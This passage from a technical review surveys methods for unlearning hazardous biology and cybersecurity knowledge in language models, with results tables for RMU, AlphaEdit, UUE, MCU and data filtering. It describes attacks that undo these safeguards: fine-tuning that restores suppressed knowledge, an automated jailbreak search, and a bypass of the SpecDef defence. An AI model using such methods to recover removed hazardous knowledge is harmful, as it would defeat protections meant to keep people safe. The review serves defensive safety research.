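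Here *V* is a random list of +1s and −1s, *c* sets the strength, and ⊙ multiplies matching entries. Suppose $v_f$ = (3, 1, 1) and $v_r$ = (1, 1, 3). The importances are about 1.39, 0.69 and 0.29, or 1, 0.5 and 0.21 after scaling. With *V* = (1, −1, 1) and *c* = 10, the target is (10, −5, 2.1). The first feature moves most because it is three times as active on hazardous text as on retained text.

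However, the other features also change. The forget loss compares the whole activation with *T*, so it pulls unimportant features towards zero rather than towards their original values. This may matter little in practice, because the model forgot almost nothing when Chen and colleagues set the entire target to zero. That result fits the earlier finding that RMU depends on making activations large.

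These are their results on Zephyr, in percent:

| Retain set and method | MMLU | Biology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 58.5 | 64.7 | 44.8 |
| Wikitext, RMU | 56.9 | 28.8 | 28.0 |
| Wikitext, SRMU | 57.1 | 28.5 | 25.8 |
| Same field, RMU | 51.9 | 48.5 | 41.1 |
| Same field, SRMU | 52.5 | 38.3 | 37.1 |

The two methods performed almost identically with Wikitext as the retain set. With the harder retain set, SRMU removed much more biology knowledge than the other method at a similar MMLU score, but Zephyr still scored 13 points above chance on biology and lost six points on general knowledge. Wikitext was still the better retain set for both methods.

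Without the importance map, MMLU fell to 51.7% even with Wikitext, which Chen and colleagues take as evidence that selecting features matters. But removing the map also makes the target longer unless *c* is reduced to compensate, and a longer target is known to do more damage. Chen and colleagues report only overall MMLU scores, so we can't tell from their results whether SRMU spares introductory virology.

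### Directions that retained inputs do not use

Null-space projection protects what the model should keep by limiting weight changes to directions in which the retained inputs have no component. These changes can't affect the model's output on those inputs.

Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, brought this idea to fact editing. They took the projection technique from Adam-NSCL, a 2021 method for teaching a network new tasks without losing old ones. With the keys of the retained facts as the columns of $K_0$, AlphaEdit allows only changes Δ to the MLP's second matrix that satisfy

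$$\Delta K_0 = 0$$

so that $(W + \Delta)K_0 = WK_0$, and every retained key gives the same output as before. To find such changes, the program estimates $K_0$ from 100,000 Wikipedia facts and calculates how strongly the keys use each direction. It keeps the directions whose strength (an eigenvalue of $K_0K_0^\top$) is at most 0.01, and combines them into a projection matrix *P*. Multiplying any proposed change by *P* removes the part that would disturb the retained keys. MEMIT balances new facts against old ones in a single sum of errors, whereas AlphaEdit protects the old ones first and fits the new ones with whatever freedom is left.

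In the small example used earlier for ROME, *W* is the 2×2 identity matrix. Suppose the only retained key is (0,1), and an editor wants the key (1,1) to give (0,2). The change may act only on the first number of a key, so the solution is

$$W + \Delta = \begin{pmatrix}0&0\\1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The new key gives (0,2) and the retained key still gives (0,1). But the key (1,0), which was not on the list, now gives (0,1) instead of (1,0). If the list had included both (0,1) and (1,0), it would have covered every direction, and no edit would have been possible.

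The guarantee therefore covers only the facts in the sample. After 2,000 CounterFact edits made in batches, Llama 3 gave the right answer for neighbouring subjects 67.9% of the time with AlphaEdit and 51.6% with MEMIT, compared with 89.5% before editing. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, obtained nearly the same result. They also tested up to 10,000 edits and found that performance held up to 3,000 but deteriorated after about 5,000, when general abilities and the refusal of unsafe requests also declined.

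*Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies null-space projection to unlearning. It cites AlphaEdit as the inspiration for guiding changes into the null space and, like AlphaEdit, takes the projection step from the 2021 work. This directly links fact editing to the unlearning of hazardous knowledge; RMU's developers had connected the two more loosely.

UUE inserts an extra matrix after the MLP in several middle layers. The matrix starts as the identity, so at first it changes nothing. For each token of hazardous text, UUE finds an activation that would make the original text more likely, then fits the matrix to produce the exact opposite of that activation. A projection built from retained text restricts the change, and an exact formula gives the solution, as in ROME. UUE-L is a version with fewer trainable parameters.

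The method also cannot remove hazardous text that uses only directions that retained text uses too, because no permitted change affects it. Wang and colleagues can relax the restriction by also allowing changes in directions that retained text uses slightly, up to a threshold. In a test on fictitious authors, a looser threshold harmed retained knowledge without improving forgetting, while a stricter one weakened forgetting.

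On WMDP, they report these scores, in percent:

| Model and method | Biology | Cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, original | 64.5 | 44.5 | 60.8 |
| Zephyr-7B, RMU | 40.9 | 30.4 | 42.4 |
| Zephyr-7B, UUE | 37.0 | 33.8 | 48.7 |
| Zephyr-7B, UUE-L | 35.8 | 33.1 | 49.3 |
| Yi-34B, original | 75.3 | 49.7 | 72.6 |
| Yi-34B, RMU | 51.2 | 29.0 | 70.6 |
| Yi-34B, UUE | 45.2 | 27.4 | 71.0 |

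UUE outperforms RMU on most of these scores, and also did better on the much smaller Phi-1.5B. But RMU does far worse here than in Li and colleagues' experiments, where it lowered Zephyr's biology score to 31.2% and left MMLU at 57.1%.

Wang and colleagues describe their MMLU evaluation as focusing on topics similar to biosecurity and cybersecurity, which may partly explain the gap on MMLU. In Li and colleagues' results, Zephyr's average on the four nearby subjects is 58.9% before RMU and 45.8% after it, close to the 60.8% and 42.4% in this table. If so, UUE's 48.7% is a modest gain over RMU on subjects close to the target, but UUE also removes less of the targeted knowledge than RMU did in the original experiments.

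The comparison on Yi is more doubtful. RMU's cybersecurity and MMLU scores match those Li and colleagues published, but its biology score is 51.2%, whereas they reported 30.7%. Compared with the published RMU results, UUE scores 0.4 points higher on MMLU but also 14.5 points higher on hazardous biology, which means it removes less of that knowledge.

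## Whether the knowledge is removed or only suppressed

After RMU, Zephyr-7B does little better than guessing on WMDP's biology questions. The low score alone doesn't show whether the knowledge is gone or only suppressed. Researchers have tested for removal in three ways, and RMU does much better on some tests than on others.

### Three standards of removal

The behavioural standard requires the model not to give the answer. If it has unlearned where the Eiffel Tower is, it should stop naming Paris, however the question is worded.

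The activation standard requires that nobody be able to read the answer from the model's activations. A model can meet the behavioural standard but fail this one if a middle layer encodes "Paris" and the model then outputs something else. Patil and colleagues found traces of deleted facts in model activations after using ROME to delete them.

The relearning standard compares the unlearned model with one that never had the knowledge. If both train on the same new text, the unlearned model should not learn to answer "Paris" any sooner than the other. If it does, its weights still held information that helped it relearn the answer.

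Shankar and colleagues use a similar scale that runs from behavioural suppression through weaker internal representations to true forgetting. They count a model as having truly forgotten if it is equivalent to one retrained without the forget set. They consider this the minimum meaningful defence for hazardous knowledge, and none of the methods they reviewed achieves it.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give a precise definition of removal. Let *Y* be the answer to a question, θ the trained weights and *U* the unlearning method. The method has removed the answer if

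$$I(U(\theta), Y) = 0$$

where *I* is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. Their example is the founding of the World Health Organization in 1948. If it had been founded in 1949 instead, and the model had learned that date, the weights after unlearning should not differ in any predictable way. Nobody can rerun history to check this, so in practice researchers look for signs that the information is still there.

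Rapid relearning strongly suggests that the knowledge was only suppressed. Slow relearning is weaker evidence that it was removed, because a developer can make a model hard to train without removing any knowledge.

### RMU's own tests

Li and colleagues tested RMU against the activation standard with linear probes, which are simple classifiers. Each probe was trained to predict the correct answer out of four options from the activations of one layer. They trained probes for every layer on half of the WMDP biology and cybersecurity questions and tested them on the other half. The probes did only slightly better than chance. Li and colleagues concluded that RMU does more than superficially hide the knowledge.

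A failed probe does not establish that RMU removed the knowledge. RMU trains the model so that its activations on hazardous text lie near a single point, so a probe in the later layers can detect little whether or not the weights still contain the answer. In the layers below the three that RMU changes, the activations are the same as in the original model, so a failed probe there is no evidence about unlearning. Deeb and Roger argue more generally that linear probes can find information in activations but are not powerful enough to detect it in weights.

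Li and colleagues checked the behavioural standard with a small jailbreak test. An automated search needed fewer than 50 steps to make the ordinary Yi-34B answer two hazardous requests. The unlearned version still produced gibberish after 2,500 steps, which took more than seven hours on one graphics processor.

This is some evidence that RMU is harder to bypass than a refusal. But it covers two requests and one type of attack, which relies on gradients that RMU may flatten. In adversarial studies, other researchers have recovered supposedly unlearned knowledge, including from RMU models.

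Li and colleagues conceded that RMU "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it". They therefore applied CUT, the initial version of their method, to Mistral-7B, the model from which Zephyr was made, and then fine-tuned the result on the cybersecurity forget set until the loss stopped falling. Its WMDP cybersecurity score recovered. Although this experiment did not test RMU itself, they drew the same conclusion about it and called for research on preventing relearning.

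However, the model could have learned the material again from the forget set, whose passages were chosen to match WMDP's topics. Li and colleagues did not compare this with fine-tuning a model that had never known the material, so their result doesn't show whether fine-tuning recovered suppressed knowledge or taught it again.

### Training on some facts and testing on others

Deeb and Roger solved this problem by retraining the model on some of the unlearned facts and testing it on others. Suppose a model has unlearned the years of 785 twentieth-century events. The tester trains it on the correct years for 628 of them, then asks about the other 157. Learning when a treaty was signed doesn't reveal when an unrelated bridge opened. So if the model can now date the 157 events, the information must still have been in its weights after the unlearning, and the retraining only undid the suppression.

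They used four sets of questions, each split this way. One covered dates of events, and another covered MMLU subjects grouped so that they had little in common. A third was a version of WMDP without skill-based questions or questions that shared information. The fourth was about invented people with random birth years, which the researchers first had to teach the model.

Most of the experiments used Llama 3 8B and three methods: RMU, gradient ascent with ordinary training on a retain set, and training on wrong answers. Unlearning used plain sentences, while retraining and testing used multiple-choice questions. The main results come from settings that reduced the model's accuracy on the retain set by at most 5%.

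They measured success with a recovery rate:

$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining}}{\text{accuracy of the original model after the same retraining}}$$

Both accuracies are for the facts left out of the retraining. For everything the model had learned in its original training, the rate was at least 88% with all three methods. This slightly overstates how much knowledge remained, because some correct answers are guesses, but most of it was still there. If the original model scores 65%, for example, a rate of 88% means a score of about 57%, which is 80% of the original's lead over chance.

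The researchers used the invented birthdays to check this reasoning. When they retrained a model that had never seen any of the birthdays on some of them, it scored at most 31.2% on the rest, so learning some birthdays hardly helped with the others. This check is less reassuring for WMDP, because retraining on multiple-choice questions could teach a model to use clues such as the length of the options. But retraining also brought back the dates of events, and four-digit years don't differ in length.

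Even when Deeb and Roger applied RMU so strongly that accuracy on the retain set fell to 25%, retraining restored most of the dates. They also tested the unlearned Zephyr-7B that Li and colleagues had released, and it regained most of its lost accuracy.

When the model had learned the birthdays through fine-tuning, RMU still had a high recovery rate, but the other two methods had rates below 35%. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning changes a model only superficially, which makes its effects easier to reverse. If so, benchmarks such as TOFU, which use fictitious material, may make unlearning methods look more thorough than they are on knowledge from ordinary training.

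A low recovery rate would not prove removal. If a method hid every fact in a different part of the model, retraining on some facts might not uncover the rest. Deeb and Roger tried to build a difficult case. They taught birthdays to the first half of a model's layers, then trained only the second half to hide some of the birthdays while still giving others. Accuracy on the hidden birthdays fell to 35%, and retraining brought it back to 83%.

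The test also requires facts that are independent of each other. It can't assess whether a skill such as programming has been removed, because practising one part of the skill helps with the rest. This limits its use in cybersecurity, where many WMDP questions involve reading code.

### The weights that encode a concept

Another approach is to examine the weights directly. In *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025) looked for "concept vectors", individual vectors in a model's weights that each encode a particular concept. They converted weight vectors into rankings of the vocabulary and identified those whose top words were related. The top words for a Harry Potter vector, for example, might be the names of characters and places in the novels. Their benchmark, ConceptVectors, contains hundreds of concepts from two open models.

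Existing unlearning methods left the vectors that encoded a concept almost unchanged. They mostly suppressed these vectors while the model was running, so the model stopped generating text about the concept. Deleting a vector directly removed the associated knowledge and made the model less vulnerable to attacks.

The earlier paper *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Hong, Zou and colleagues, 2024) examined what unlearning changes, using ten concepts per model from the same benchmark. It started from the key-value view of the MLP, in which the input determines a coefficient, or weight, for each value vector. Unlearning could change the value vectors, their coefficients, or attention.

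They unlearned the concepts in Llama 2 and OLMo, two models with 7 billion weights each, then restored one of these parts at a time, in groups of five neighbouring layers. They scored each restoration by how far it closed the gap between the unlearned model's predictions and the original's. For example, if the average squared difference fell from 10 to 2, the score would be 0.8.

Restoring the value vectors had almost no effect, with scores below 0.001 in every layer. Restoring the coefficients in just the last two or three layers gave scores of at least 0.8, and restoring coefficients and attention together gave more than 0.9. The value vectors therefore still worked, but the unlearned model no longer activated them in the same way.

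The result for the value vectors is more convincing than the one for the coefficients. The restored coefficients came from the original model, which had already computed its answer by the last layers, so copying them may have partly copied the answer. This problem doesn't affect the finding that restoring the old value vectors made no difference.

The experiment tested DPO and a version of gradient ascent, not RMU. Part of the conclusion still holds for RMU, because it changes only three layers and leaves any knowledge stored outside them in place. It is unknown how much hazardous knowledge those layers held to begin with.

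### Relearning in 2026

By early 2026 researchers had proposed many methods to stop relearning. In February, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues compared ten of them in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026). They counted how many training steps a model treated with each method needed to score above 60% on WMDP's biology questions. They tested up to five learning rates, which set the size of each step. All ten models passed 60% at one or more learning rates. The table shows four of the models at the two highest rates.

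| Model | Starting score | Steps at second-highest rate | Steps at highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, no unlearning | 48.2% | 20 | 10 |
| Llama 3.1 8B with RMU | 25.9% | 30 | 23 |
| Llama 3.1 8B with TAR | 29.0% | 66 | 66 |
| Filtered training data | 40.8% | 47.6% after 510 steps | 126 |

TAR is designed to resist further training. The last row shows the model that O'Brien and colleagues trained on data without texts related to biological threats.

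Of these experiments, this one comes closest to directly testing the relearning standard, and RMU clearly fails it. The unlearned Llama started 15 points below the filtered model but, at the highest rate, was more than five times as fast to reach 60%. The exact ratio means little because the two are different models with different training. The ordinary Llama also gained at least 12 points in 10 to 20 steps, so some of the improvement in every row probably came from adapting to the test.

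Rosati and colleagues also proposed their own defence, SpecDef. It greatly strengthens a few directions in some of the weight matrices and adds layers that cancel the effect, so the model answers as before. The loss becomes extremely sensitive to small changes in the weights, so ordinary training breaks the model instead of improving it. When the directions were strengthened enough, every training run on an unlearned Llama broke the model, usually within about ten steps.

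But SpecDef doesn't remove any knowledge. Rosati and colleagues proved that an attacker who understands the defence can restore fast training by making the model larger, with the size growing in proportion to the effort. The proof covers a broad class of methods that work by slowing training down. The researchers recommend looking for a different kind of defence.

In May, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, reported a large improvement on the test that Deeb and Roger had designed. They first asked why relearning is so easy. Most of the variation in a model's activations lies along a few dominant directions, which many different texts share. Unlearning mainly changes the activations along these directions, and retraining on related text quickly changes them back. In a simplified model of training, the share of the change that relearning reverses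 along direction *k* is about

$$1 - e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T}$$

where $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance along that direction, *T* is the number of retraining steps and *c* is a constant. Suppose retraining has reversed 95% of the change along one direction. Along a direction with a hundredth of the variance, it has reversed only 3%.

Their method, MCU, therefore removes the dominant directions from the activations before calculating the forget loss, so that unlearning has to work through the minor ones. They combined it with two earlier techniques. MLP Breaking pushes the output of each MLP on hazardous text towards a right angle with its original output, and CIR removes dominant directions from the gradient before each update. These are some of the results for Llama 3.1 8B, in percent:

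| Method | MMLU | Cyber, unlearned | Cyber, retrained | Biology, unlearned | Biology, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 52.8 | 28.7 | 54.6 | 26.7 | 49.8 |
| RMU + MCU | 49.3 | 28.8 | 53.9 | 28.0 | 48.7 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 65.0 | 20.2 | 37.2 | 22.1 | 29.7 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 64.7 | 25.9 | 31.6 | 22.8 | 26.4 |

The MMLU scores are from the cybersecurity runs. Before unlearning, the model scored 57.6% on cybersecurity, 64.0% on biology and 65.1% on MMLU.

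The best combination kept both hazard scores close to chance after retraining, with almost no loss of general knowledge. But adding MCU to RMU alone made hardly any difference, and CIR accounts for much of the gain. RMU was also at a disadvantage because the retain texts came from the same fields as the forget texts, which had weakened it in earlier experiments.

Several details suggest caution about MCU. Its biology score after retraining was 36.7% when it removed two directions and 24.3% when it removed four. The formula above also implies that enough retraining would eventually reverse the changes along the minor directions. Xiao and colleagues argue separately that the gradients along these directions average out, so an attacker could not reliably rebuild them even with unlimited steps, but this argument relies on the same simplified model of training. They did not test jailbreaks.

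In November, *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) reported a method that makes the loss on harmful text nearly flat around the released weights, so each training step has little effect. The researchers added it to NPO, the more controlled form of gradient ascent, and unlearned the biology material in Zephyr-7B. After three passes of retraining on samples from the forget set, accuracy on WMDP rose from 26% to 51% with NPO alone but stayed at 26% with the new method. With 60 retraining samples, accuracy was 63% with NPO alone and 36% with the new method.

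The last figure is still ten points above where the model started, and retraining on only 60 samples is a mild test. In a separate experiment, Nguyen and colleagues trained a protected chat model on harmful requests and answers. After five passes through the data, 1% of its replies were harmful, but after 100 passes 52.5% were, only slightly less than with two older defences. They conclude that the method slows harmful training but doesn't prevent it. Their experiments didn't include RMU, so they don't show whether the method could repair RMU's weakness.

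### Models that never saw the material

The surest way to keep knowledge out of a model's weights is not to train the model on it. Li and colleagues mentioned this option in 2024 but objected that attackers could add the information by fine-tuning. O'Brien and colleagues measured how hard that would be.

They compiled a list of technical terms from the documents in WMDP's biology forget set. Their strict filter removed every training document that contained at least two of the terms, about 8% of the total. In a milder version, a small classifier checked the flagged documents from the final stage of training and kept the harmless ones. The filtering used less than 1% of the training computation. They then trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without filtering, and found no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

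To test whether the filtered models would relearn the hazardous knowledge, they fine-tuned them on the biology forget set for 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this much better than models protected after training. Earlier studies had undone most of those later protections within a few hundred steps. The filter and the attack drew on the same collection of papers, so the filter was unusually well matched to the test.

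O'Brien and colleagues got stronger evidence by fine-tuning models on Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They compared the filtered models with ones protected by circuit breaking, a relative of RMU that pushes activations on hazardous text to a right angle with the original ones. The circuit-breaking models quickly regained their hazardous knowledge, while the filtered models gained none. The articles can't have taught the answers, or the filtered models would have learned them too. Circuit breaking had therefore suppressed knowledge that was still in the weights. The experiment didn't include RMU, but the filtered models are the kind of comparison that Li and colleagues' fine-tuning test lacked.

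Rosati and colleagues found that a filtered model passed 60% on WMDP's biology questions after only 126 training steps. O'Brien and colleagues had trained the unfiltered version of that model only until it reached 50%. The filtered model, which had never seen the material, is unlikely to have overtaken it by learning biology in 126 steps, so it probably learned something about the test instead.

Filtering doesn't help when someone supplies the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from abstracts of biology papers and gave the models each question with its abstract. The filtered models did well, which confirms the concern that Shumailov and colleagues raised with their tiger example. Circuit breaking made it harder for models to use the abstract, so the two methods complement each other. None of the defences worked when the researchers fine-tuned a model and also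 gave it the abstract.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest this weakness could be useful in closed models. A provider could give vetted users access to a database of sensitive research and withhold it from everyone else, without keeping a second model trained on the material.

They also tried training models on false statements about biological threats, hoping to make relearning even harder. This did not convincingly improve on filtering, and it often raised the models' scores on hazardous questions, possibly because the models still learned enough about the subject from the false texts to use clues in the test.

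A developer has to decide before training what to filter, and filtering may help little with some kinds of knowledge. Hacking, for example, depends heavily on general programming ability, which most developers want their models to have. A strong programmer can work out an attack that no training text described, whereas the result of a virology experiment is much harder to deduce.

### When suppression may be enough

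Li and colleagues can reply that the relearning results don't count against the use they had in mind, a closed model whose weights users can't access. Such a model needs to meet only the behavioural standard, but it must do so for every prompt an attacker might try.

Deeb and Roger accept that removal is a stronger property than safety requires, since a model could in principle resist jailbreaks while the knowledge stays in its weights. But they object that jailbreak resistance is hard to measure directly in practice, and researchers have tended to overestimate it. A model that withstands every known attack may fail against the next one. Removal would make the model safe against attacks that nobody has thought of yet.

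The reply is reasonable for a provider that treats unlearning as one layer of protection among several. Li and colleagues tried one automated attack, and RMU made it much harder. An extra obstacle is useful even if it isn't permanent. But the provider must still guard the weights as carefully as if it had never unlearned anything, because anyone who steals them can bring the knowledge back. It also has to repeat the unlearning whenever a customer fine-tunes the model, even on harmless text, since the Wikipedia experiment shows that ordinary training can undo a related method.

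## Whether knowing where knowledge sits helps to remove it

Retraining brings back most of the knowledge that RMU and similar methods hide, possibly because these methods change weights other than the ones that hold it. RMU's developers, for example, never tried to find out where a model stores virology. Researchers disagree about whether unlearning would last longer, and do less harm to other knowledge, if it changed the weights that hold the target knowledge.

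The idea has some support from image recognition. In *Improved Localized Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Memorization*, Torkzadehmahani, Nasirigerdeh and colleagues (2024) introduced a method that resets and retrains the weights it identifies as most critical to the forget set. On three image datasets, unlearning worked better with this method than with methods that change every weight. But they consider unlearning in language models a substantially different problem. Selective Synaptic Dampening, which also came from image classification, did badly on WMDP.

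Researchers can either search a finished model for the weights that hold some knowledge, or train the model so that the knowledge goes into weights they chose in advance. Nearly all the disagreement is about the first approach.

### The wrong weights work about as well

In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) tested three existing localization methods by trying to remove a tenth of TOFU's material on fictitious authors from Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B. Each method ranked the value vectors in the models' MLPs by their relevance to that material. The researchers then used NPO to unlearn the material, changing only the top 10% of the vectors, and compared the result with changing a random 10%.

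They scored each run by the balance between forgetting and retention over the whole course of unlearning, because a single measurement could favour a method that happened to stop at a good moment. With Llama, the random vectors scored 0.529 and the best localization method scored 0.525, where higher is better. With OLMo, the scores were 0.582 and 0.542.

The localization methods may have picked the wrong vectors. To rule this out, Lee and colleagues built models in which they knew the right ones. They first trained a model on the retain set only. Then they chose 10% of the value vectors at random and trained the model on the forget set, letting only those vectors change, so whatever it learned about the forget-set authors had to come from those changes. Finally, they unlearned the forget set, once by changing those same vectors and once by changing a different random 10% that had played no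 part in learning it.

The table shows the average scores over five runs. WGA is a weighted form of gradient ascent.

| Method | Llama, right vectors | Llama, other vectors | OLMo, right vectors | OLMo, other vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WGA | 0.593 | 0.586 | 0.605 | 0.609 |
| NPO | 0.619 | 0.625 | 0.639 | 0.638 |
| DPO | 0.492 | 0.497 | 0.568 | 0.561 |
| RMU | 0.502 | 0.506 | 0.439 | 0.437 |

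The right vectors did better in four of the eight comparisons and worse in the other four. No difference came close to statistical significance. Five runs can't rule out a small benefit, but the largest gap between the averages was 0.007.

Lee and colleagues also considered that all four methods might waste the advantage of knowing the location, because they set a target for the model's outputs or activations rather than its weights. So they tried training each MLP layer to reproduce the outputs it had before the model learned the forget set. Training the other vectors achieved this about as well as training the right ones. They concluded that unlearning doesn't depend on changing one particular set of weights.

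This is good evidence against the claim that localization spares other knowledge, but much weaker evidence about whether the unlearning lasts. When the researchers changed only the other vectors, the ones trained on information about the authors were unchanged, so other parts of the model must have been cancelling their effect. Hase and colleagues think a fact edit can similarly override the original fact without replacing it. The scores measure only the models' outputs, so they can't show whether knowledge was removed or suppressed.

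Lee and colleagues also acknowledge that they artificially confined learning to chosen vectors, and that the result may not carry over to models trained in the ordinary way. They studied only MLPs.

### Looking a fact up and reading it out

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, argue that localization helps if it finds the right stage of recall. They start from Geva and colleagues' account, in which early MLPs look up facts about the subject and later layers extract the answer. If unlearning disables only the extraction, the association is still in the activations, and a differently worded question may elicit it by another path. Changing the MLPs that look up the fact should keep it out of the activations.

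To find these MLPs, they used 1,567 athletes who each play basketball, baseball or football. They trained simple classifiers to predict an athlete's sport from the activations after each layer. Accuracy rose sharply between layers 2 and 7 in Gemma 7B, and between layers 2 and 8 in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B. The researchers took the MLPs in those layers as the ones that look up the sport.

For CounterFact, whose answers are too varied for such a classifier, they worked backwards from the answer. They altered the signal along one connection at a time, first to find the components that directly affect the final scores, and then to find the MLPs that affect the answer by feeding into those components. They treated these MLPs as the lookup layers.

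Causal tracing ranks components by their effect on the output, so it favours those that read the fact out. On CounterFact, it mostly picked extraction layers in two of the three models, though it found some lookup layers in Gemma 2 9B. But in one set of edits, it selected 30% of the weights in the extraction MLPs and 36% of those in the lookup MLPs.

In one experiment, Guo and colleagues made the models forget which athletes play basketball, applying the same unlearning loss to different sets of weights. The table gives accuracy in percent, and lower accuracy is better for the basketball players.

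| Weights changed | Basketball players, original prompt | Basketball players, multiple choice | Other athletes | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup MLPs | 0.2 | 11.0 | 99.5 | 61.3 |
| Causal tracing's choice | 20.1 | 84.9 | 99.8 | 61.1 |
| All MLPs | 0.0 | 27.9 | 99.4 | 60.6 |
| All weights | 0.0 | 19.6 | 98.5 | 59.5 |

After unlearning in the weights that causal tracing picked, the model still chose the right sport in most multiple-choice questions. Unlearning in the lookup layers worked far better, but changing every weight also worked fairly well. Good localization helped here mostly by avoiding a bad choice of weights.

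The relearning results are similar. The researchers gave 16 or 64 athletes a false sport, retrained the models on the true sports of half of them, and tested the other half, as Deeb and Roger had done with dates and other facts. Retraining recovered up to 63% of the forgotten information when they had used causal tracing to choose which weights to edit, but only about 20% when they had edited the lookup layers. This is often the headline result, but in an appendix Guo and colleagues describe the results for editing all the weights, all the MLPs or a random selection as competitive with those for the lookup layers. On CounterFact, retraining recovered no more than 7% after any kind of edit, so the test couldn't distinguish between them.

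Classifiers trained on the activations supported this explanation more directly. In models edited at the locations found by causal tracing, the classifiers could still identify the athletes' original sports from the early layers almost perfectly. Editing the lookup layers left the weakest trace of the original sports, although some of the unlocalized edits did about as well in Gemma 2 9B.

So it matters which stage of recall unlearning targets, at least for facts as simple as an athlete's sport. Targeting the right stage is unlikely to be enough to remove hazardous knowledge. With its usual settings, RMU works only at about the depth where Guo and colleagues found the lookup layers, yet retraining still undoes it.

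### Unlearning tested against known locations

Neither of these studies measured whether an unlearning method changes the weights that hold the target information when it isn't directed to particular weights. In an ordinary model nobody can check, because nobody knows which weights those are. Using a localization method to identify them would only show whether the two methods agree. Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *LACUNA* by choosing where the information would be stored before the models learned it.

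They continued training OLMo 2 1B and OLMo 3 7B on ordinary text mixed with profiles of 1,200 invented people, including details such as email addresses and driver's license numbers. They split the profiles into six groups, three for the forget set and three for the retain set. Training on each group could change only its own random 5% of the eligible weights, scattered individually through the model, while training on ordinary text could change all of them. With 1% or 2%, the models didn't memorize enough.

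After unlearning, the researchers scored each weight by how much it had changed. They then calculated the probability that a random weight from the forget groups' share had a higher score than a random weight from elsewhere. This probability would be 1 for a perfect method and 0.5 for one that ignored the knowledge's location. They tried several ways of scoring a change, including whether it reversed what training had done to the weight, and kept the most favourable result for each method.

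They tested AlphaEdit, the null-space fact editor; MemFlex, one of the localization methods that Lee and colleagues had examined; and SimNPO, a simplified NPO that can change any weight. For comparison they built OracleGrad, which combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set, and changes only the weights that hold the forget set. These are the results for email addresses in the 1B model. The last two columns give the percentage of tokens in the right answer that the model still predicted.

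| Method | Localization | Forget set | Retain set |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 0.500 | 63.2 | 58.8 |
| MemFlex | 0.500 | 36.8 | 98.0 |
| SimNPO | 0.515 | 17.7 | 100.0 |
| OracleGrad | 0.915 | 1.6 | 100.0 |

The three real methods barely located the information, and scores were almost the same for the other kinds of personal data and for the 7B model. OracleGrad scored high because it was given the location. The important question is whether having the location helped it remove the information.

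The benefit was inconsistent when measured by outputs alone. In the 7B model, SimNPO lowered the MMLU score by 25 to 31 points, while OracleGrad never lowered it by more than 1.5. But MemFlex, whose localization score was at chance, lowered MMLU no more than OracleGrad did and made the 7B model forget roughly as thoroughly. MemFlex did make the model much less confident of the answers it was meant to keep. These mixed results fit Lee and colleagues' finding that unlearning in the wrong place can still produce the desired outputs.

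Boglioni and colleagues then tested whether the forgetting lasted. They fine-tuned each unlearned model on other personal data it had already memorized, from outside both the forget set and the retain set. Then they asked about each of 100 forgotten profiles 200 times and counted the profiles for which the model revealed the answer at least once. Email addresses leaked for many profiles with AlphaEdit and MemFlex, fewer with SimNPO and the fewest with OracleGrad.

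SimNPO was an exception for phone numbers and driver's licenses, where it resisted the attack as well as OracleGrad did. The 7B model also leaked no phone numbers after unlearning with MemFlex, which Boglioni and colleagues could not explain. A method can therefore do well in this test without specifically changing the right weights.

The comparison is also confounded, because OracleGrad differs from the other methods in both its training objective and the weights it changes. The researchers didn't run the same objective on a random set of weights of the same size. Lee and colleagues included that control but measured only outputs. Until someone combines the two designs, it is uncertain how much of OracleGrad's durability comes from knowing where the knowledge is.

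A larger limit is that the researchers assigned LACUNA's facts a location. Boglioni and colleagues accept that ordinary training may not store memories so locally. If it spreads a piece of knowledge across most of the model, even a better localization method could not find a small set of weights that holds it. Such spreading seems more likely for a field such as virology, which a model learns from thousands of texts, than for one person's email address.

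### Fact editors as unlearning methods

Good localization seems likely to help fact editors, and some of them do unlearn well. In *Editing as Unlearning*, Li, Wang and colleagues tested their proposal of editing a model to refuse. They chose 40 real-world facts for Llama 2 7B to forget, all learned in its original training. The scores below measure how much of the right answer's wording appears in the model's reply. Before unlearning, the model scored 0.82.

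| Method | Forgotten facts | Retained facts |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent with a retain set | 0.30 | 0.62 |
| DPO | 0.36 | 0.45 |
| ROME | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| WISE | 0.28 | 0.76 |
| AlphaEdit | 0.08 | 0.69 |

AlphaEdit and WISE balanced forgetting and retention better than the two unlearning methods. ROME and MEMIT wrecked the retained facts along with the forgotten ones, which fits ROME's earlier trouble with long series of edits. Because many questions can share the same refusal, the researchers joined five questions into one and made a single edit for all five. In a test with 80 forgotten facts, this brought ROME and MEMIT almost level with AlphaEdit.

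WISE and AlphaEdit did not perform well in every setting, although the researchers' summary says they did. In Mistral 7B, WISE reduced the score on retained facts to 0.13. On invented contracts that the researchers had taught Llama 2 by fine-tuning, AlphaEdit's score for retained facts was only 0.25.

Even the good results don't show that finding where a fact is stored helps to remove it. WISE stores its edits in additional weights, and AlphaEdit changes a standard range of layers without tracing each fact. In LACUNA, AlphaEdit's changes were no more concentrated on the right weights than random changes would be.

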